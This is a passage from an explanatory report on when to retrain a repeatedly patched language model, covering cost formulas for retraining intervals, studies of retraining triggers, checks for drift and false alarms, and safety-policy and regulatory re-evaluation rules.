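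Another rule is to retrain when an error budget runs out. In certified unlearning, each removal uses up part of a proven limit on the gradient residual. The average time per removal, including retraining, depends on how many removals fit within that limit. On the billion-link graph that Yi and Wei tested, a batch of removals took 20 seconds and a retrain took 1.91 hours, about as long as 340 batches. If 250 batches fit between retrains, retraining would raise the average time per batch from 20 seconds to about 48.

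Large language models have no such proof, so their budget would have to rest on measured drift. An Oxford AIGI essay suggests a rule of this kind, in which regulators would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested. Exceeding the limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The essay adds that nobody has fully developed this idea, and the choice of distance is a serious obstacle, because successful patches also increase that distance.

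The company can also retrain when the model fails a check. This responds to actual damage, but only damage that the check can detect.

### The best fixed interval

A simple calculation shows what a good schedule depends on. The numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose a clean retrain costs C and removes all drift. Each patch adds d to a loss that the company bears again at every later patch, through wrong answers and lost customers. Both are in thousands of dollars. The first patch after a retrain comes with no inherited loss, the second with d, the third with 2d, and so on. Over N patches this adds up to about dN²/2. Adding the retrain and dividing by N gives

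average cost per patch ≈ C/N + dN/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer, and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/N² + d/2, is zero:

N = √(2C/d)

If C = 10,000 and d = 0.5, then N = √40,000 = 200. Retraining and drift each cost 50 per patch. A company that makes 500 patches a year would retrain about every five months. Halving or doubling the interval would raise the average cost per patch from 100 to 125, so rough estimates of C and d are good enough.

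A C of 10,000 means $10 million, which is low for a leading model. If retraining cost $200 million, the best interval would be about 894 patches, or 21 months. By then the company would probably have released a new major version. If that version came from a new pretraining run, it would remove the drift at no extra cost, so the company might never retrain for that purpose alone.

The formula assumes that old errors neither fade nor grow. Suppose instead that a share a of the inherited loss survives each patch, as in the recursion for D. If a is below 1, the loss levels off at P = d/(1 − a). A retrain at that point saves P at the next patch, aP at the one after, then a²P, as the loss climbs back. The total saving is

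P/(1 − a) = d/(1 − a)²

If C is larger than this, retraining is never worthwhile. With d = 0.5 and a = 0.99, the loss levels off at 50 and a retrain saves 5,000, half of C.

If a is above 1, the loss eventually grows so fast that the company must retrain soon, whatever the price. The table gives the best number of patches between retrainings for d = 0.5.

| Share of old loss that survives each patch | C = 10,000 | C = 100,000 |
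|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Never | Never |
| 0.995 | 335 | Never |
| 1 | 200 | 632 |
| 1.05 | 64 | 100 |

When a is 1.05, a tenfold rise in the cost of retraining lengthens the best interval by only 36 patches. The value of a therefore matters much more than the cost of retraining, but the company can't learn it from the first few patches, when all the cases look alike. If the company assumes that a is 1 and retrains every 200 patches, but a is really 1.05, its average cost per patch is about 17,300, compared with 214 at the best interval. This risk is a strong reason to add a check to any schedule.

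### Published tests of retraining rules

Most published work on when to retrain concerns models that stay the same while the world changes. A fraud detector trained on last year's payments may miss new kinds of fraud. Patching changes the model itself, but the trade-off in deciding when to retrain is similar.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the two costs over T periods:

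total cost = α × number of retrains + sum of the error rates in each period

The best schedule provably has at most T − √(α/L) retrains, where α is the cost of a retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong, and L is the most that training one period later can change the error rate. If this limit is below 1, the company should not retrain at all.

The square root has the same form as in the interval formula, with C in place of α and d in place of L. For C = 10,000 and d = 0.5, retraining can't be worthwhile for a model that will receive fewer than about 142 patches before it is replaced. This bound is safe but loose, because under steady growth a single retrain halfway through would first be worthwhile at about 283 patches.

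Regol and colleagues also propose a method for choosing when to retrain. It fits a simple regression to the accuracy of a few past models to forecast the accuracy of the current model and possible future ones. It then compares the total cost of retraining now with that of waiting, using an estimate high enough that the real cost should exceed it only 5% of the time.

The tests used two synthetic datasets and five real ones, covering electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, game reviews and wildlife photographs. The method had the lowest combined cost on six of the seven, and an older cost-based method did slightly better on flight delays. On the electricity data, it averaged 2.5 retrains when the retraining cost was low and 0.1 when it was high. Methods that retrain whenever they detect a change in the data made the same number of retrains in both cases, because they don't factor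 in cost. The models were decision trees and image classifiers, so the results don't show how well anyone could forecast the decline of a patched language model.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether a fixed schedule is good enough. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations with a simple linear classifier, allowing 5, 10 or 20 retrains per data stream. When the model stayed frozen between retrains, a fixed schedule beat two kinds of retraining trigger after both sudden and gradual changes, with accuracy roughly 9 to 16 percentage points higher on synthetic data. The triggers did better only when the data kept switching back and forth.

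The triggers failed in different ways. One started a retrain whenever the recent error rate passed a threshold, and it used up most of its retrains on random noise before the real change came. The other ran a statistical test for a change in the error rate. It missed gradual changes and often left most of its retrains unused.

In contrast, *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) found that retraining on a trigger beat retraining on a tuned schedule in all 72 simulated settings where the data changed. The trigger lowered the combined cost of retraining and lost accuracy by about a third on average. When the data didn't change, the schedule retrained about 47 times in 200 periods, and the trigger 1.4 times.

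The conflict probably comes from the information available to each trigger. Dasari's triggers used only a noisy series of right and wrong answers. Katz ran a second "shadow" model that kept learning from new data, and measured how far the deployed model's beliefs were from the shadow's. For a patched language model, the equivalent of the shadow would be a clean retrain that the company kept up to date, and a company that could afford this wouldn't need to patch. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring adds cost without helping the decision if the only way to find out whether a model is stale is to retrain and compare. The paper considers this case rare, but measuring a patched model's distance from a clean retrain comes close to it.

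Katz's correction for model age carries over more easily. The distance between the two models grows even in a stable world because the shadow model keeps learning, so Katz subtracted the distance expected for a model of the same age and retrained only when the excess was large. A company tracking how far its model has moved from the original weights could likewise subtract the movement that the same number of sound patches normally causes.

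### Predicting what a patch will do

A company can adapt the innovation test for filters to patches by predicting how a patch will change the model's answers to questions that no patch has used, then measuring the actual change.

The original weights can supply the prediction. The company applies the new patch to a copy of them, as if it were the first patch, and records how the scores change. It then applies the same patch to the deployed model and runs the same questions. Both models receive the same request, so a difference between the two results suggests that earlier patches have changed how the model responds. An invented example, in percentage points:

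| Test questions | Predicted change | Measured change | Normal variation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other wordings of the corrected fact | +50 | +31 | 8 |
| Unrelated facts | −0.1 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The patch passed its own test in both models, but in the deployed one it generalised less well (2.4 standard deviations) and did more damage to unrelated facts (3.3 standard deviations). The change in refusals is within normal variation.

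The company can estimate the normal variation by repeating the procedure with different random seeds and with early patches, before much drift can build up. It also has to keep the test questions out of the patches' training examples and the retained data used in unlearning. Otherwise the scores measure only whether the model has memorized the questions.

This check misses faults in the patching method because they damage both copies equally. It can also mislead when a patch depends on earlier ones. For example, a fine-tune that corrects excessive refusals will behave differently on the original weights if they never had that problem. In such cases, the company should skip the comparison or apply the related patches first.

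After a failed check, the company can reapply all the patches jointly to the original weights and rerun the failed questions before deciding on a clean retrain. If the scores recover, the cause was probably errors inherited from earlier patches, and this cheaper remedy is enough. If they don't, the cause is more likely to be the original weights, the patching method or conflicts among the requests. The company then has reason to consider repeating post-training, or doing a clean retrain if the fault comes from the pretraining data.

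### False alarms and worn-out tests

A company that runs 20 tests after each of 500 patches a year makes 10,000 comparisons. If the model is sound and the scores follow a bell curve, about 455 scores will differ from the expected value by more than two standard deviations through chance alone. About 27 will differ by more than three, and fewer than one by more than four. If every score more than three standard deviations off led to a $10 million retrain, false alarms would cost about $270 million a year.

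Dasari found this problem in real payment fraud data. Only 3.5% of payments were fraudulent, which made the error rate so unstable that the statistical trigger used all its retrains on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings. Serious failures of a language model, such as answering a dangerous request, may also be rare, so their measured rate can be unstable too.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses slow losses. A method called CUSUM can catch these by keeping a running total of how far each result falls below the prediction, ignoring small shortfalls, and raising an alarm when the total gets large. In Katz's simulations, CUSUM was the best alternative to the rules based on the shadow model, and the best of those rules cost only 2.5% less on average. CUSUM can work from test scores alone, so the company doesn't need a shadow model to use it.

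Tests also become less reliable as developers reuse them to choose patches. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a patch that are all equally good, and the test score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.77 points too high on average. If the developer releases the top-scoring version of every patch, the test increasingly measures how well the developer has selected for it. The test questions influence the weights through the choice of patches, even though they never enter the training data.

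The company therefore needs one set of questions for choosing patches and a separate, sealed set for deciding when to retrain. It could write 6,000 sealed questions and open 500 each month. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a small loss would be hard to detect from one month's score. Running the original model on each month's questions helps, because it provides a fixed reference and both models face the same easy and hard questions.

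### Small retrains as calibration

None of these checks measures how far the patched model is from a clean retrain. A company can estimate that distance by training a smaller model, applying its real sequence of patches, and comparing the result with a second small model trained from scratch on the corrected data. If it repeats the retrain with several seeds, it can also measure how far apart two clean retrains usually are.

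If a company reduces the number of weights and the amount of training text tenfold each, training takes roughly a hundredth of the compute, so ten small runs would take about a tenth as much as the full one. The company could use them to learn which measurements that take little compute rise with the real distance, and roughly how many patches it takes before that distance exceeds the difference between seeds.

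The comparison has to cover individual examples as well as averages. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearned models could be close to retrained ones in average accuracy and still differ greatly on single examples. Larger differences on single examples were associated with more leakage of information about the deleted data.

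For every example, Xiao and colleagues estimate the range of scores that retrained models would give. Suppose models that never saw a passage give it a score of 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An unlearned model that gives it 1.4 is within the normal range, but one that gives it −3 is eight standard deviations away and has forgotten far too much. Their method pulls each example's score towards its range and stops when, for instance, 95% of the scores fall inside. It reduced the average mismatch on single examples by up to 87%.

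The usual way to find these ranges takes tens of training runs. Xiao and colleagues propose estimating them from one run, which splits into two models partway through. Each model trains on a different half of the data, so every example is new to one of them during that stage. The procedure then merges the two models by averaging their weights, and estimates the ranges from versions saved along the way. A company would have to plan this before the original training, so it can't use the method on a model already in service.

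Small models are also an uncertain guide to large ones. In the series of 300 deletions, gradient ascent ruined Llama-3-8B much sooner than the larger Qwen3-14B. Retraining a small model can help a company choose its warning signs, but they may appear after quite a different number of patches in the full model.

### The case against retraining

Besides its cost, a retrain that starts with a new pretraining run is likely to give the model some different weak spots. The company has spent a year learning which jailbreaks work on the old model, and part of that knowledge will no longer apply. It has to search for faults again before release, and users will find some of those it misses.

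A clean retrain can also undo old fixes, because the company has to turn each patch into corrected training data. If this fails for 2% of 500 patches, ten old faults return. Keeping the test for every patch helps catch these faults, but a model may pass the old test and still fail on a different wording.

New patch requests keep arriving during the retrain. If training and testing take three months, a company that handles 500 requests a year receives about 125 in that time. Unless it can add them to the later stages of training, it has to patch the new model about 125 times on its first day. Dasari included such delays in the simulations and found that a delay longer than the planned interval could halve the number of retrains a company completed. The five-month schedule in the illustration would leave only two months between the release of one retrained model and the start of the next retrain.

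Continued training may also give much of the benefit for less compute. In Dasari's simulations, a model that learned a little from every new example did about as well without full retrains as with them. None of 54 comparisons between retraining rules showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. But the model was a linear classifier that immediately received the right answer to every example, which makes continued learning unusually easy.

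In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a long series of web snapshots in chronological order. Continued training that mixed in older text reached about the same loss on unseen web text as training from scratch, with 2.6 times less compute. The best amount of older text varied by subject, so a mixture that protects general knowledge may slow the learning of new facts in a specialised field.

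More pretraining can also make a model harder to adjust. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a one-billion-weight model after the same instruction tuning. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. If a company keeps extending pretraining, each later patch may therefore do more damage.

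These results make continued training a good alternative for keeping facts up to date. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because similar loss on web text doesn't mean similar refusals. Continued training also starts from weights trained on the deleted data, and the ordinary loss doesn't remove that data's influence, so it can't replace a clean retrain for a company whose main concern is personal data in the pretraining text.

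### Rules that count accumulated change

Regulators and companies with safety frameworks also have to decide how much a model can change before old test results stop being valid. The rules of Anthropic, the EU and the US medical device regulator all call for re-evaluation in some form, but none of them requires a company to retrain a model because it has accumulated many patches.

A fixed schedule can make evaluations worse by rushing them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began with a three-month interval between evaluations. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished an evaluation three days late, while its teams were improving the tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

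Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, or sooner if automated tests showed a large enough gain in dangerous areas. The company counted months because it had no metric for the effect of the improvements. The six-month limit was therefore the same whether a model had received five small fine-tunes or several hundred.

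Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer counts months of fine-tuning. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the catastrophic risks of all its publicly deployed models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Because the comparison is with analysed models rather than the previous version, many small capability gains can add up to require a separate analysis. But if a series of patches weakened a model's refusals without making it more capable, the separate analysis might not be required, and the change would have to wait for the next regular report.

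The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies similar rules to companies that sign its safety chapter. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds, for example because further training after release has changed the model's capabilities. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

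US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, reissued in August 2025, lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when they first apply for authorisation. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer has to set out in the plan how it will retrain the model, where a change involves retraining, and which tests each new version must pass. It also has to assess how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination, so evidence that each change is safe alone is not enough.
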